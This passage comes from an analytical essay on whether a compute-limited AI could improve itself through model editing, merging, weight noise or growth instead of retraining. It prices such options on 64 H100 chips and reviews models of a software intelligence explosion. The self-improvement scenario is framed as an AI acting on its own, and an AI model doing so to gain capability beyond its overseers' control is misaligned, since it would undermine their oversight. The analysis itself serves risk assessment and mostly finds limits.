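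In January 2026, the group that had measured the growing weights published a method that multiplies the edited matrix by a rotation instead of adding something to it (Xu, Ma and colleagues, *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, 2026). Repeated rotations can't make the matrix larger. They also can't change the length of the value that a key produces, so the method can't store some facts exactly. For example, no rotation turns Seattle's value of (1, 1), which has a length of about 1.4, into (0, 3), which has a length of 3. The method therefore looks for the rotation that comes closest to the new values while disturbing the old ones as little as possible.

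Researchers made 4,000 edits in a row to Llama 3 8B, after which ROME and MEMIT scored zero on everything. The rotation method kept 98.9% of the new facts, or 98.6% with reworded prompts, while AlphaEdit kept 90.2%, or 82.6% with reworded prompts. When the edits changed concepts instead of facts about particular things, the rotation method kept only 78.6%. The researchers report that it preserved 95.73% of the model's abilities across their general tests.

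Liu and colleagues took another route, starting from the observation that MEMIT handles 10,000 facts well in one batch and badly one by one. The batch solution needs only two sums over the edits, and both can be kept as running totals:

$$A_j=A_{j-1}+k_jk_j^{\top},\qquad B_j=B_{j-1}+r_jk_j^{\top},\qquad W_j=W_0+B_jA_j^{-1}$$

This leaves out two weighting constants. *A*₀ is computed from the keys of the original knowledge, and *B*₀ is zero. For edit *j*, *r*ⱼ is the gap between the new value and what the *original* weights *W*₀ produce, so no edit builds on the errors of earlier ones, and the order of the edits makes no difference.

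They also prove worst-case limits on how large the weights can become. The limit grows linearly with the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, and logarithmically if each edit protects the earlier keys but still starts from the current weights. With the running totals, the limit stays constant.

The table gives the scores, in percent, of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, after 1,000 and after 10,000 single edits with this method.

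| Test | 1,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| New facts recalled | 98.8 | 91.3 |
| Same, prompt reworded | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| Unrelated answers preserved | 11.3 | 8.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| Judging sentiment | 83.0 | 81.5 |
| Judging grammar | 71.5 | 72.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 83.5 | 80.5 |

A model that can still do all this after 10,000 edits is much better than one that outputs random characters. The general scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests that each test has about 200 questions, so a change of two or three points could be chance.

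The rest of the table is less encouraging. The model gives the new answer to only half of the reworded prompts and preserves few of the unrelated answers. The score for unrelated answers was already very low after 1,000 edits, and without a score for the unedited model, it is hard to say how much of that is due to editing. Scores after 10,000 edits were better on a set of ordinary question-and-answer facts, at 84.5% for reworded prompts and 37.2% for unrelated answers.

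The guarantee covers edits to one layer, or to several layers with separate goals, but not methods like MEMIT, in which a change to one layer changes the input to the next. The weights of the earliest edited layer still grew by about 25% between 1,000 and 10,000 edits.

The two 2026 papers report conflicting results for older methods. Liu and colleagues find that AlphaEdit fails after about 2,000 edits to the chat version of Llama 3 8B, while the rotation paper reports that Llama 3 8B still recalls 90% of the edited facts after 4,000 AlphaEdit edits. Slightly different models and settings may explain this, but each group was comparing AlphaEdit with its own method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

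Time is another limit. The rotation method takes 18.6 seconds per fact on one chip, so a million facts would take about seven months. These methods are also not designed to raise general ability, so even a perfect repair would only keep it from falling.

### Skills instead of facts

When the edit adds a fact, the formula only has to store an answer that the person making the edit already knows, but a skill has to work on inputs that nobody listed in advance. Meng and colleagues say that MEMIT does not cover spatial or temporal reasoning, or mathematical, linguistic or procedural knowledge.

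It is certainly possible to write a skill into weights by hand. This network outputs the larger of any two inputs that are not negative:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For the inputs 7 and 3, the hidden units are 3 and 4, and the output is 7. For 2 and 5, they are 5 and 0, and the output is 5. The network needed no training because its weights can be worked out from the algorithm. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers published in 2023, turns a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a small transformer that runs it.

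The researchers made Tracr to test interpretability tools on networks whose workings they already knew. Adding a compiled program to a trained language model also requires knowing how the model represents a list or a number, and getting the rest of the model to use the new part at the right moments. The benefit is limited, because anyone who can write down the algorithm can give the model ordinary software that runs it, which takes less compute and makes fewer mistakes. Compiled weights would be most useful for abilities such as judgement or planning, but nobody has a program for those.

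Adding a task vector can move a reasoning skill from one model to another, but producing the vector takes a training run. Networks that generate weight changes also need training, though it happens at an earlier stage. In 2022, Meng and colleagues tested two of these networks on GPT-2 XL, MEND and the older KE, after retraining both on facts like the ones they would have to edit. The edited models gave the new answer to at least 95% of reworded prompts. But they answered correctly about similar subjects only 5.5% of the time with MEND and 6.9% with KE, compared with 78.1% before editing, so the networks had largely learned to make the model repeat the new answer.

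Later networks of this kind adapt a model to whole tasks. Text-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in 2025, takes a description of a task and outputs a small set of weight changes for a language model in a single step. It learned to do this from hundreds of tasks, so it probably draws on skills already learned in training. An AI with little compute could still use it to adapt itself to a new task with almost no computation, though this would not make the underlying model more capable.

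Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of editing beyond facts in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*. They gave a model one simple example of each behaviour they wanted, then tested it on harder cases. For instance, it learned from "The pilots screen incoming flight data" and then had to choose the right verb in "The author that likes the assistants screens new documentaries frequently". Other examples dealt with stereotypes, capital cities and recent events. They allowed the edited model's loss on ordinary text to rise by only a tiny amount, at most one part in 100,000 in the strictest version.

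Under these rules, a standard lightweight form of fine-tuning beat both MEMIT and fine-tuning all the weights. The gains were small for every method. In one comparison, the best method raised the success rate by 4.8% and the next best by 0.3%. So gradient training beat the editing formula at generalising from an example while leaving the rest of the model alone, though the models were small (up to 6.9 billion weights) and the work dates from 2024.

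### Would understanding the weights be enough?

Optimists can reply that editing is crude because our understanding of networks is crude. ROME and MEMIT came from a rough picture of how a network looks up facts, and they can already change thousands of them. Meng and colleagues ended the MEMIT paper by asking whether interpretability-based methods might become a common alternative to fine-tuning. If researchers, or an AI, understood how a network plans or checks its own work as well as they now understand how it recalls a capital city, they might be able to directly improve the parts that do this. Forum writers who imagine a model rewriting itself rely on the same extrapolation.

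The usual objection that such understanding is far away looks stronger than the objection that reaching it would take too much compute. Tracing GPT-J for MEMIT used 501 facts with 10 samples of noise for each. With 28 layers and about ten tokens per sentence, that is some 1.4 million short runs and about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 35,000 times less than pretraining a 7-billion-weight model. Checking an edited model for side effects on a million tokens takes even less. An AI with modest hardware could run thousands of such experiments on a small model. The difficulty is knowing which experiments to run and what to write into the weights based on the results.

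There is stronger evidence that understanding is far away. Even for facts, the best-studied case, tracing was a poor guide to where an edit would work. Researchers can't yet change a fact in a model and reliably change what follows from it too. The repairs to sequential editing come from linear algebra about how keys and values interfere, and none of them required finding out how a model reasons. They would work much the same for any lookup table.

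Knowing how a network does something is also different from knowing how to do it better. An AI that fully understood its own planning could remove an obvious flaw, such as a step that interferes with another, and that might help a good deal. To improve further, it would need a better way to plan, which would most likely come from training or long experimentation. Direct editing looks most promising for bringing out or repairing abilities the network already has, much as Gröger and colleagues' fixed shifts do.

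Researchers could also design a network from the start to be easy to edit. Hewitt and colleagues tried this with the Backpack, a language model that gives each word a set of vectors for its different uses and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of these vectors. For each example, they fine-tuned only about ten of the model's 800,000 or so vectors, which produced the 4.8% gain. They then added the resulting change in a small Backpack's predictions to the predictions of GPT-J, a model 35 times larger. Under the strictest limit on damage, this raised GPT-J's success rate by 4.1%, compared with 1.0% from editing GPT-J itself. An easily edited small model can therefore correct a large one, but both have to run.

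## Whether gains accumulate over repeated reuse

For a network to keep improving through repeated merges or enlargements, each round has to start from the result of the last and add to its gains. Some evidence so far suggests that gains don't accumulate this way. Long series of edits damage a model unless the editing formula is designed to prevent this, and each extra block of repeated layers helped Ng's model less than the one before. Few projects have carried the same weights through many rounds, and the best documented of them trained a network to play a video game.

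### OpenAI Five and Rerun

OpenAI Five, a neural network that played the five-against-five video game Dota 2, beat the world champions in April 2019. It learned by reinforcement learning, mostly by playing against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single training run that lasted ten months. During that time the game's publisher released new versions, and OpenAI gave the network new information and new actions and at one point more than tripled its size. Starting again after each change would have taken too long, so the team carried the weights over, a process they called surgery. They did this more than twenty times, about once every two weeks.

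Like Net2Net, surgery aims to make a new network that performs exactly as well as the old one. To add units to an ordinary layer, the team set their incoming weights randomly and their outgoing weights to zero. The new units therefore have no effect on the next layer at first, and because their incoming weights differ, training can find a different use for each.

The large enlargement in August 2018 was harder. It doubled the width of the network's central layer and increased the total from 43.8 million to 156.7 million weights. That layer feeds its output back into itself at every time step, so the team could not keep the new units from affecting the old ones. Instead, they gave the new weights small random values, as large as possible without a noticeable loss of skill.

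The team handled changes to the game differently, introducing a new rule or action in a few practice games and slowly raising the share to 100%. When they skipped this step and gave the network control of an action that a script had handled, it used the action badly, then started to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone used it badly. Removing things was mostly impossible, so the network kept receiving inputs it no longer needed, which the team set to constants.

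After the championship, they trained a second network, Rerun, from random weights on the final design.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 months (180 days of training) | 2 months |
| Compute for adjusting the weights | 6.7 × 10²² FLOP | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Surgeries | over 20 | none |

Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, with about a fifth of the compute, and it was still improving when the team stopped it. (The compute figures leave out the machines that played the practice games. Adjusting the weights accounted for only about 30% of the money.)

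The case for reuse is that the network kept its skill through all those changes. Berner and colleagues estimate that twenty restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months instead of ten, though they admit they would then have made fewer changes. They also had a strong player throughout, which let them test features that matter only at a high level of play. They switched to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match, which would have been impossible if they had needed to restart training.

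The team reports that OpenAI Five, which had undergone surgery, "ultimately plateaued at a weaker skill level" than Rerun, which was trained from scratch. This is evidence against accumulation, but it doesn't isolate the harm done by surgery. Rerun also had the full-sized network from the start and a simpler training schedule based on lessons from the long run, whereas the team had worked out OpenAI Five's settings while training it. There was also only one run of each kind.

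This history is a less useful model for a line of successors than "over twenty surgeries" suggests. Only one surgery made the network much larger. Most of the others added a few inputs or new game items, and the network gained its skill from continuous training. Reusing the weights helped the team find the right design faster. Once the team knew the design, a fresh run used less compute than the training that led to it and produced a better network.

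### The warm-start gap

Reusing weights can lower a network's accuracy on new images even when its size and task stay the same. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019), Ash and Adams trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, until it stopped improving. They then continued training it on all of CIFAR-10 and compared it with a network trained on the full set from random weights. Both networks learned to label every training image correctly. On new images, the randomly started network got 78.0% right and the warm-started one got 74.4%.

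The gap between warm-started networks and those trained from scratch was 6.4 points on a similar set with 100 categories and almost nothing on photographs of house numbers, an easier task. It barely appeared in logistic regression, a much simpler model. In the test most relevant to repeated reuse, images arrived 1,000 at a time and the network trained to convergence after each delivery. The warm-started network trained much faster in every round, but its accuracy fell increasingly behind that of a network trained from scratch each time.

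Ash and Adams looked for training settings that would close the gap. Some did, but with those settings the network took about as long to train as one started from scratch, and its final weights bore little resemblance to its initial ones.

Their remedy, shrink and perturb, shrinks all the weights and adds a little noise before each new round of training. With a shrink factor (λ) of 0.6, the network matched the accuracy of a fresh start and still trained much faster. Somewhat smaller factors gave higher accuracy than a fresh start. Mallik and colleagues later used the same step when growing networks.

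The likely reason is that the old images, which the network already fits, produce almost no correction to the weights, while new images produce large corrections and so dominate the second round from the start. Shrinking the weights makes the network less sure of its old answers without changing them. In a plain two-layer network, shrinking with λ = 0.6 multiplies the outputs by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so scores of 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog" become 1.8 and 1.08. "Cat" still wins, but the odds in its favour drop from about 7 to 1 to about 2 to 1. The old images now produce corrections too, so the old and new data influence training more equally.

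These experiments trained the network for hundreds of passes over small image sets, with no learning-rate schedule or data augmentation. Language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times. Warm starts can also help when the new task has little data, as Ash and Adams point out, and this is normal in fine-tuning. So the gap is a reason for caution about repeated reuse, but we shouldn't expect it to be the same size in language models.

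### Networks that stop learning

A network that trains for long enough on changing data can gradually lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which the network loses old skills. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training image classifiers on a long series of equally difficult tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. Early on, the networks classified up to 88% of new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear model, which has no hidden layers, or worse.

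In another experiment, the network first learned five categories of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. Continuing from the previous weights gave higher accuracy than retraining from scratch until about 40 categories, so a test of only five rounds would have favored reuse. After that it fell behind, and at 100 categories it was 5% less accurate.

A simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning did worse still. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although its task had not changed. After 20 million steps it failed every time. The ant and OpenAI Five both trained with PPO, so loss of plasticity is one possible reason OpenAI Five levelled off below Rerun, though nobody has shown this.

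In the failing networks, more and more units stopped responding to any input, the weights kept growing, and the remaining units became increasingly alike. Penalising large weights helped, and so did shrink and perturb. Continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values at every step, worked most reliably. Dohare and colleagues conclude that ordinary gradient training needs continual randomness to avoid the problem, and that the problem isn't inherent in neural networks.

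### Do language models lose the ability to learn?

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) ran the most direct test in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights (excluding the token tables) on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

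All the models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined from the first cycle onwards. Larger ones first got better at it, presumably because the other languages helped, and declined later. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline, *T*, grew with the number of weights, *P*:

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

For 1 billion weights, the fit (with the unrounded exponent, 0.8269) gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion weights it gives about 9 trillion tokens, only five times as many for seven times the weights. Extra size delays the problem but doesn't remove it. The problem also occurs without abrupt changes of language, since models with up to 27 million weights declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together.

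The formula was fitted to models of at most 314 million weights, so applying it to much larger ones is a long extrapolation, and the fit has some clear outliers. The effect was also small enough that differences between the languages often hid it. If the formula holds, though, loss of plasticity should not stop a line of growing models. A network that doubles in size every round and trains on 20 tokens per weight each time has seen fewer than 40 tokens per weight in total, however many rounds there have been, whereas the decline would begin at about 1,250 for a network of 8 billion weights. The danger is much bigger for a network that stays the same size and keeps training. Llama 3 8B, at nearly 1,900 tokens per weight, would already be past the point where the decline begins.

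A related problem has appeared in a real model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. The base model improved throughout pretraining. But the version fine-tuned after 3 trillion tokens scored about 2 to 3% lower on several tests than the one fine-tuned after 2.3 trillion, and about the same as the one fine-tuned after 1.5 trillion. A 7-billion-weight model showed no such drop up to 3 trillion tokens, which agrees with the formula.

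Springer and colleagues argue that longer training makes a model more fragile. In their controlled experiments on small models, the same amount of random noise in the weights did more damage the longer the model had trained, and so did the same fine-tuning recipe. This is a problem for reuse methods that take little compute, because merging, adding noise and editing all change the weights and work only if the model still performs well afterward. Gan and Isola found that adding random noise to a larger model's weights is more likely to produce a good model, so size may offset the fragility. But if each round of reuse adds training without making the model larger, the model would become harder to modify each time.

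Resetting the weights isn't an obvious solution for language models either. *FIRE* (2026) pretrained a GPT model with 100 million weights on Wikipedia text, then trained it on a mixture that also included web pages. The longer the first stage lasted, the worse the model did in the second, but resetting all the weights gave even worse results. Shrink and perturb recovered some of the lost performance. The paper's own method, which moves each weight matrix slightly towards one that preserves lengths and angles, recovered more. Some of the damage may be ordinary overfitting, since the model and the first dataset were small.

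### Merges of merges

Public leaderboards for open-weight models filled up with merges of earlier merges, and Automerger produced more of them automatically. Scores rose over successive generations, so the gains appear to accumulate.

Gains from repeated merging may not accumulate, because a merge of merges, like EvoGM's second round, is still a weighted sum of the original models. Averaging models A and B, and then averaging the result with C, gives a model that is a quarter A, a quarter B and half C, which a single merge could also produce. (TIES and DARE discard some changes but add none from outside.) Repeated pure merging therefore only chooses proportions for the original fine-tuned models. It may find better proportions than a person would guess, but it is limited by the same floor as the average merge of many specialists.

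To get past that floor, something has to add new information between merges, as people were doing on the leaderboards. In *EvoMerge*, a short first draft by a single author, Jiang (2024) repeated this process in a loop. He merged pairs of 7-billion-weight models, fine-tuned the children on pairs of better and worse answers, scored them on samples from two common-sense tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and merged the best to make the next generation. He ran the loop three times, using the winner of each run as a parent in later runs. The reported scores are averages over the leaderboard's six tests.

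| Run | Generations | Best parent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 74.74 | 74.83 |
| 2 | 5 | 74.83 | 74.81 |
| 3 | 6 | 75.28 | 75.29 |

After 16 generations, the best model scored about half a point higher than the best model of the first run. Nearly all of that gain came from a new parent, another developer's merge, which already scored 75.28 when it joined the third run. Within each run, the gain was at most 0.09 points. Jiang meant the second run to improve school maths. Its winner scored 70.05 there, compared with 67.32 for the first run's winner, but one of the other parents had started at 73.16.

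This evidence is weak because the six tests in the average include the two that guided the selection, he gives no scores for individual generations, and the tables contain at least one copying error (two different parents have identical scores on five of the six tests). It is still the closest we have to a record of merging over many generations, and it shows almost no accumulation of gains, even with fine-tuning in every round. Ishibashi and colleagues scored three rounds on separate questions, but none of their merges built on a previous winner. No study seems to have measured the gain per generation on fresh tests.

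Without such a study, a rising line of scores has at least three possible causes:

- **Fresh training by others.** Each new fine-tuned model that joins the family tree brings in data and compute from outside, sometimes including answers written by a much stronger model. The tree then records the progress of everyone who contributed to it. Bigger projects blur the line in the same way. Goddard and colleagues note that joining layers from trained models was the first step in building SOLAR-10.7B and Yi-9B, but it was only the first step.
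- **Selection on the same test.** Suppose a model gets half of 1,000 questions right, and each round produces 100 variants that change the answers to 20 questions at random. The best of the 100 will gain about 11 questions by luck. If the next round starts from that variant and uses the same questions, the luck carries over and more is added to it. After ten rounds the score is up by about nine points, with no improvement at all on new questions.
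- **New ability.** A later generation would have to solve fresh problems that none of its ancestors could, after allowing for any training that happened along the way.

Of these three, only new ability would let gains accumulate over successive models, and there is the least evidence that merging produces it. Leaderboard scores can't separate it from the other two, because people optimized merges for the same few tests that determined their ranking, and few entries recorded how much training the parent models had received.

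### Growing a model more than once

Growth doesn't have the same mathematical ceiling as merging, because every round includes training, but there is hardly any evidence on repeated growth. Mallik and colleagues tested only single enlargements and list growth in several steps as future work. FLM-101B was grown in stages, but without a comparison run. OpenAI Five had one large enlargement. In the only controlled comparison, by Du and colleagues, doubling twice did worse than growing in a single step. Nobody has reported a case in which each stage kept the saving from the one before.

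Suppose each model is grown from the last, has twice as many weights, and trains on 20 tokens per weight. If the smallest takes 1 unit of compute, the next two would take 4 and 16 when trained from random weights. If each enlargement saves a quarter of that compute, the whole series takes 1 + 3 + 12 = 16 units, the same as training the largest model directly. A quarter is the break-even saving for any number of doublings. At the 35% that Du and colleagues measured for a single enlargement, the series would take 14 units, so someone who wants only the largest model saves only one eighth. Someone who has a use for every model saves the full 35% on each enlargement.

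Even 35% may be optimistic for the second and third steps, because it came from a small model that had barely trained. In practice, developers would want each model to be as good as possible before using it to build the next, but the long training this requires makes a model a poor starting point for growth. The shrinking step in Mallik and colleagues' recipe might ease this conflict, but only by giving up some of the earlier training.

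## What a compute-limited AI could afford

A small budget buys far more merging and random search than growth. To put numbers on this, suppose an AI has 64 chips like NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre chip, and keeps them working at 40% of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In a month of 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, they do

$$64 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 2.6\times10^{6} \approx 6.6\times10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

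One month of this compute budget would pretrain a dense model with about 23 billion weights from scratch, at 20 tokens per weight. Training Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or eleven months of the budget. The budget is far below the compute thresholds in AI laws, which a later section covers.

### A month's work on a small model

The table prices each operation for a dense model with 7 billion weights.

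| Operation | FLOP | Time on 64 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Merging two models | 7 × 10¹⁰ | under a second |
| Scoring 1,000 merge recipes | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3 minutes |
| Writing 10,000 facts with MEMIT | about 10¹⁹ | 7 minutes |
| Scoring 5,000 noisy copies | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 9 minutes |
| Pretraining the model from a random start | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 2.7 days |
| Doubling it, if growth saves 40% | 1.4 × 10²² | 6.4 days |
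| Training the doubled model from a random start | 2.4 × 10²² | 10.6 days |

The first four times are optimistic. Generating text rarely reaches 40% of a chip's peak speed, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, and the merge takes longer than a second in practice because the machine has to read and write large files. The editing time assumes that the work MEMIT did in 7.4 hours on one machine would take one H100 just as long, and that 64 chips could split it evenly. But even if scoring ran ten times slower, over a thousand recipe searches would fit in the month.

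The AI can search almost freely, and it would run out of good test questions long before it ran out of compute.

At 20 tokens per weight, training a model twice the size from scratch takes four times as much compute as training the original did. Growing the original instead might save 40% of that, about the best that anyone has reported, which still leaves 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 times the original compute. Even with a 40% saving every time, the first two doublings take about a month in total, the third takes 102 days and the fourth takes more than a year.

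After three doublings, or about four and a half months, the AI would have a model with 56 billion weights. Training a similar model from random weights would take 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly half of what Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. The 56-billion-weight model might be better than Llama 3 8B at some things, but the AI could have downloaded Llama 3 8B on the first day.

### The same sums for 1.6 trillion weights

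Now suppose the AI starts from a much stronger downloaded model, the larger one in DeepSeek's V4 series, which has 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active. Its pretraining used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the 64 chips 12 years.

Memory is the first problem. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 1.6 terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill 20 chips. The 64 chips together hold 5.1 terabytes, enough for two copies plus the working memory needed to answer questions. At two bytes per weight, only one copy fits.

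Merging two such models still takes little compute, about 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP. Scoring 1,000 merge recipes on the same school maths problems takes 3.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 20 minutes, since only the active weights count toward the compute. But the machine also has to build each candidate and load it into the chips. If that takes three minutes per candidate, the search takes two days, nearly all of it spent moving data. Scoring would also take longer for current reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before they answer. At 10,000 tokens per problem instead of 300, it would take 11 hours.

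As a rough guess, writing 10,000 facts by editing would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or an hour, if the work grows in proportion to the number of active weights. But MEMIT's formulas were designed for dense models, and an edit to a mixture of experts has to account for the router sending the same subject to different experts.

Doubling the model would take too much compute. At the same number of tokens per active weight, it would take 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 48 years on these chips, or 29 years with the 40% saving. The doubled model also wouldn't fit in the chips' memory. Training normally stores each weight and two running averages of its past corrections, at four bytes each. That takes 19 terabytes for V4 at its current size, or the memory of 240 chips, and twice as much after doubling.

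In the month, the AI could do a lot of lightweight fine-tuning, which leaves most of the weights frozen. At 10 FLOP per active weight per token, the 64 chips could train V4 on about 135 billion tokens of reinforcement learning. The month's compute is 0.7% of what DeepSeek used for pretraining.

### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare an improvement that adds a few points on a maths test with one that slightly lowers the loss on ordinary text. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to rise for an unimproved model to match the improved one. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the improvement, and a model of the same family would need an estimated compute *C*′ to reach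 that score without it, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

In one example, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each school maths problem, and a fine-tuned copy of the model picked the one it rated most likely to be right. This beat a version with 175 billion weights that had been fine-tuned to answer directly. The larger model had taken 26 times as much compute to pretrain, so the gain was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute more than 26-fold. Fine-tuning the copy that rated the solutions took about 0.05% of the pretraining compute, but answering each question took 200 times more compute than without this method.

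Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. This is encouraging for a compute-limited AI, since a month on the 64 chips provides 0.7% of V4's pretraining compute. But the survey covers tools, prompting, choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data, not merging, growing, noise or editing.

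For those methods the gain has to be worked out from other people's scores, which isn't always possible.

| Method | Result | Compute-equivalent gain | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding layers, then training | Du and colleagues' model with 7 billion weights | 1.55 | loss on general text |
| Merging nine specialists | Wang and colleagues' models with 32 billion weights | about 2.9 over the average specialist | loss on maths, science and coding |
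| Searching for merge recipes | Akiba and colleagues' Japanese maths model | can't be estimated | 250 maths problems |
| Keeping one noisy copy | Cendra and colleagues' models with 1.5 billion weights | just under 2 on Countdown, none on MATH-500 | one number puzzle, one maths test |
| Repeating layers | Ng's leaderboard model | can't be estimated | six general tests |
| Editing facts | MEMIT on GPT-J | undefined for false facts, about 1 for unrelated ones | factual questions |

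Growth is the easy case, because Du and colleagues measured its benefit in compute to begin with.

The merging figure is an estimate from Wang and colleagues' numbers. Going from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, a factor of 64, cut the loss of the nine-way merge by 41.9%. Merging nine specialists cut the loss by 12.8% compared with the average specialist, and the gain over the best one would be smaller. If loss falls by the same proportion with every doubling of size, merging cut the loss by as much as using about 2.9 times as many weights would. If every size was trained on the same amount of text, the larger model would also take about 2.9 times as much compute to train.

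With noise added to its weights, the best single copy of the model with 1.5 billion weights scored 15.1% on Countdown, while an unaltered model with 3 billion scored 15.5%. The gain is therefore just under 2, again assuming equal amounts of training text. This figure is misleading because doubling the model's size barely helps on Countdown, so an improvement of three points looks like a doubling of compute. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high gain may only mean that more compute does little for that test. When they assumed a straight-line relation between score and the logarithm of compute, they estimated a gain of 1,200,000 for fine-tuning plus voting on one maths benchmark, and they regard some of these estimates as implausibly high.

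Akiba and colleagues' 52% on Japanese maths can't be converted into a compute gain without scores for larger models of the same family on those 250 problems. Ng's result can't be converted either, because the larger models on the leaderboard differed from his in much more than compute. The conversion hardly makes sense for editing, since no amount of extra pretraining would teach GPT-J that the Space Needle is in Paris, and so there is no *C*′. MEMIT hardly changed the score on unrelated facts, so the gain there is about one.

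The gains also multiply different amounts of compute. A growth factor of 1.55 applies to the AI's own training run, so a month of compute would do the work of 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1% of V4's pretraining. A merge or a noisy copy applies to the downloaded model. If either had a gain of 2 on V4 across all tasks, a few hours' work would add the equivalent of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the 64 chips 12 years. This is why the hidden-capacity view matters so much to an AI with few chips. So far the evidence for gains of that size comes from narrow tests, and Hitit and colleagues' broader comparison of merges found none close to it.

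### Does retraining hold back a feedback loop?

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes a loop in which AI systems do all the research on AI software, better software makes them better researchers, and progress speeds up even though hardware stays fixed. Eth and Davidson see two main obstacles: experiments need compute, and training each new generation could take months. Reusing weights might remove the second obstacle, and Tom Davidson's note for Forethought estimates how much that would help.

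His simplest argument treats progress as two steps, improving the software and then retraining. His median guess is that software must double in quality about five times before the pace of software research doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, retraining must also take half as long. A doubling of training efficiency normally goes into a better model, but the AI could use one extra doubling to train an equally good model in half the time. Software then has to double about six times instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, retraining makes it two, and acceleration takes twice as long.

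Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which an AI that can do all the research has just finished a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP. Half of the compute used for that run then goes to research and half to continual retraining. The table gives the number of months until software quality becomes infinite, though in reality it would reach some limit before then.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
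|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process take about three times as long with 100-day runs and about twice as long with 30-day runs. Both slowdowns are much larger than 20% because the spreadsheet starts with full automation arriving suddenly, while training runs are still long. The simple argument assumes that developers have been shortening their runs all along.

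In the middle row, an AI that could skip retraining would save eleven months compared with 100-day runs. But the "no retraining" column assumes that every software improvement applies instantly to the existing model. Davidson thinks this is reasonable for better prompts, tools and running efficiency, and perhaps for fine-tuning. Merging and editing are also quick enough to fit this assumption, but neither can put a new architecture or a better training method into old weights, so an AI that relied on reuse would get only part of each improvement.

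Some of Davidson's other assumptions make retraining look too easy. Shorter runs require spreading the work over more chips at once, and he says the delay could be much longer if this fails. Others make retraining look too hard. He has research and training happen one after the other, but in practice research continues during a training run. His numbers are also rough. In the text, effective training compute rises a hundredfold in 200 days, but in the accompanying table it rises only thirteenfold.

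The scenario's run of 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days also needs about 450,000 times the compute of 64 chips.

In a later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) find that retraining matters even less. They ran many simulations with randomly drawn assumptions and a ceiling on how good software can get. They put the chance that AI makes more than three years' progress in one year at 56% without retraining, and at 57% when each doubling of the pace also requires training time to halve. The estimates are close partly because the starting speed already allows for training time. Progress also slows down in many of the simulations, and extra time for training runs makes it slow less sharply. By their formula, their median assumptions imply about 20 doublings before the pace doubles, so adding one more changes little. They say they don't put much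 faith in the specific numbers.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates whether gains compound from how fast they do. He compares two quantities. One is how much a small improvement in AI raises the productivity of the next round of research, and the other is how much harder further progress has become. If their ratio *R* is above 1, improvements grow from round to round, and if it is below 1, they fade. The length of the development cycle, τ, doesn't enter into *R*. It does limit the speed, because even with very fast research the gains can't grow at a rate above

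$$\frac{\ln R}{\tau}.$$

With *R* = 1.5 and a cycle of three months, gains would take at least five months to double. If reusing weights cut the cycle to a week, the minimum doubling time would fall to 12 days. With *R* below 1, a shorter cycle only makes the gains fade sooner.

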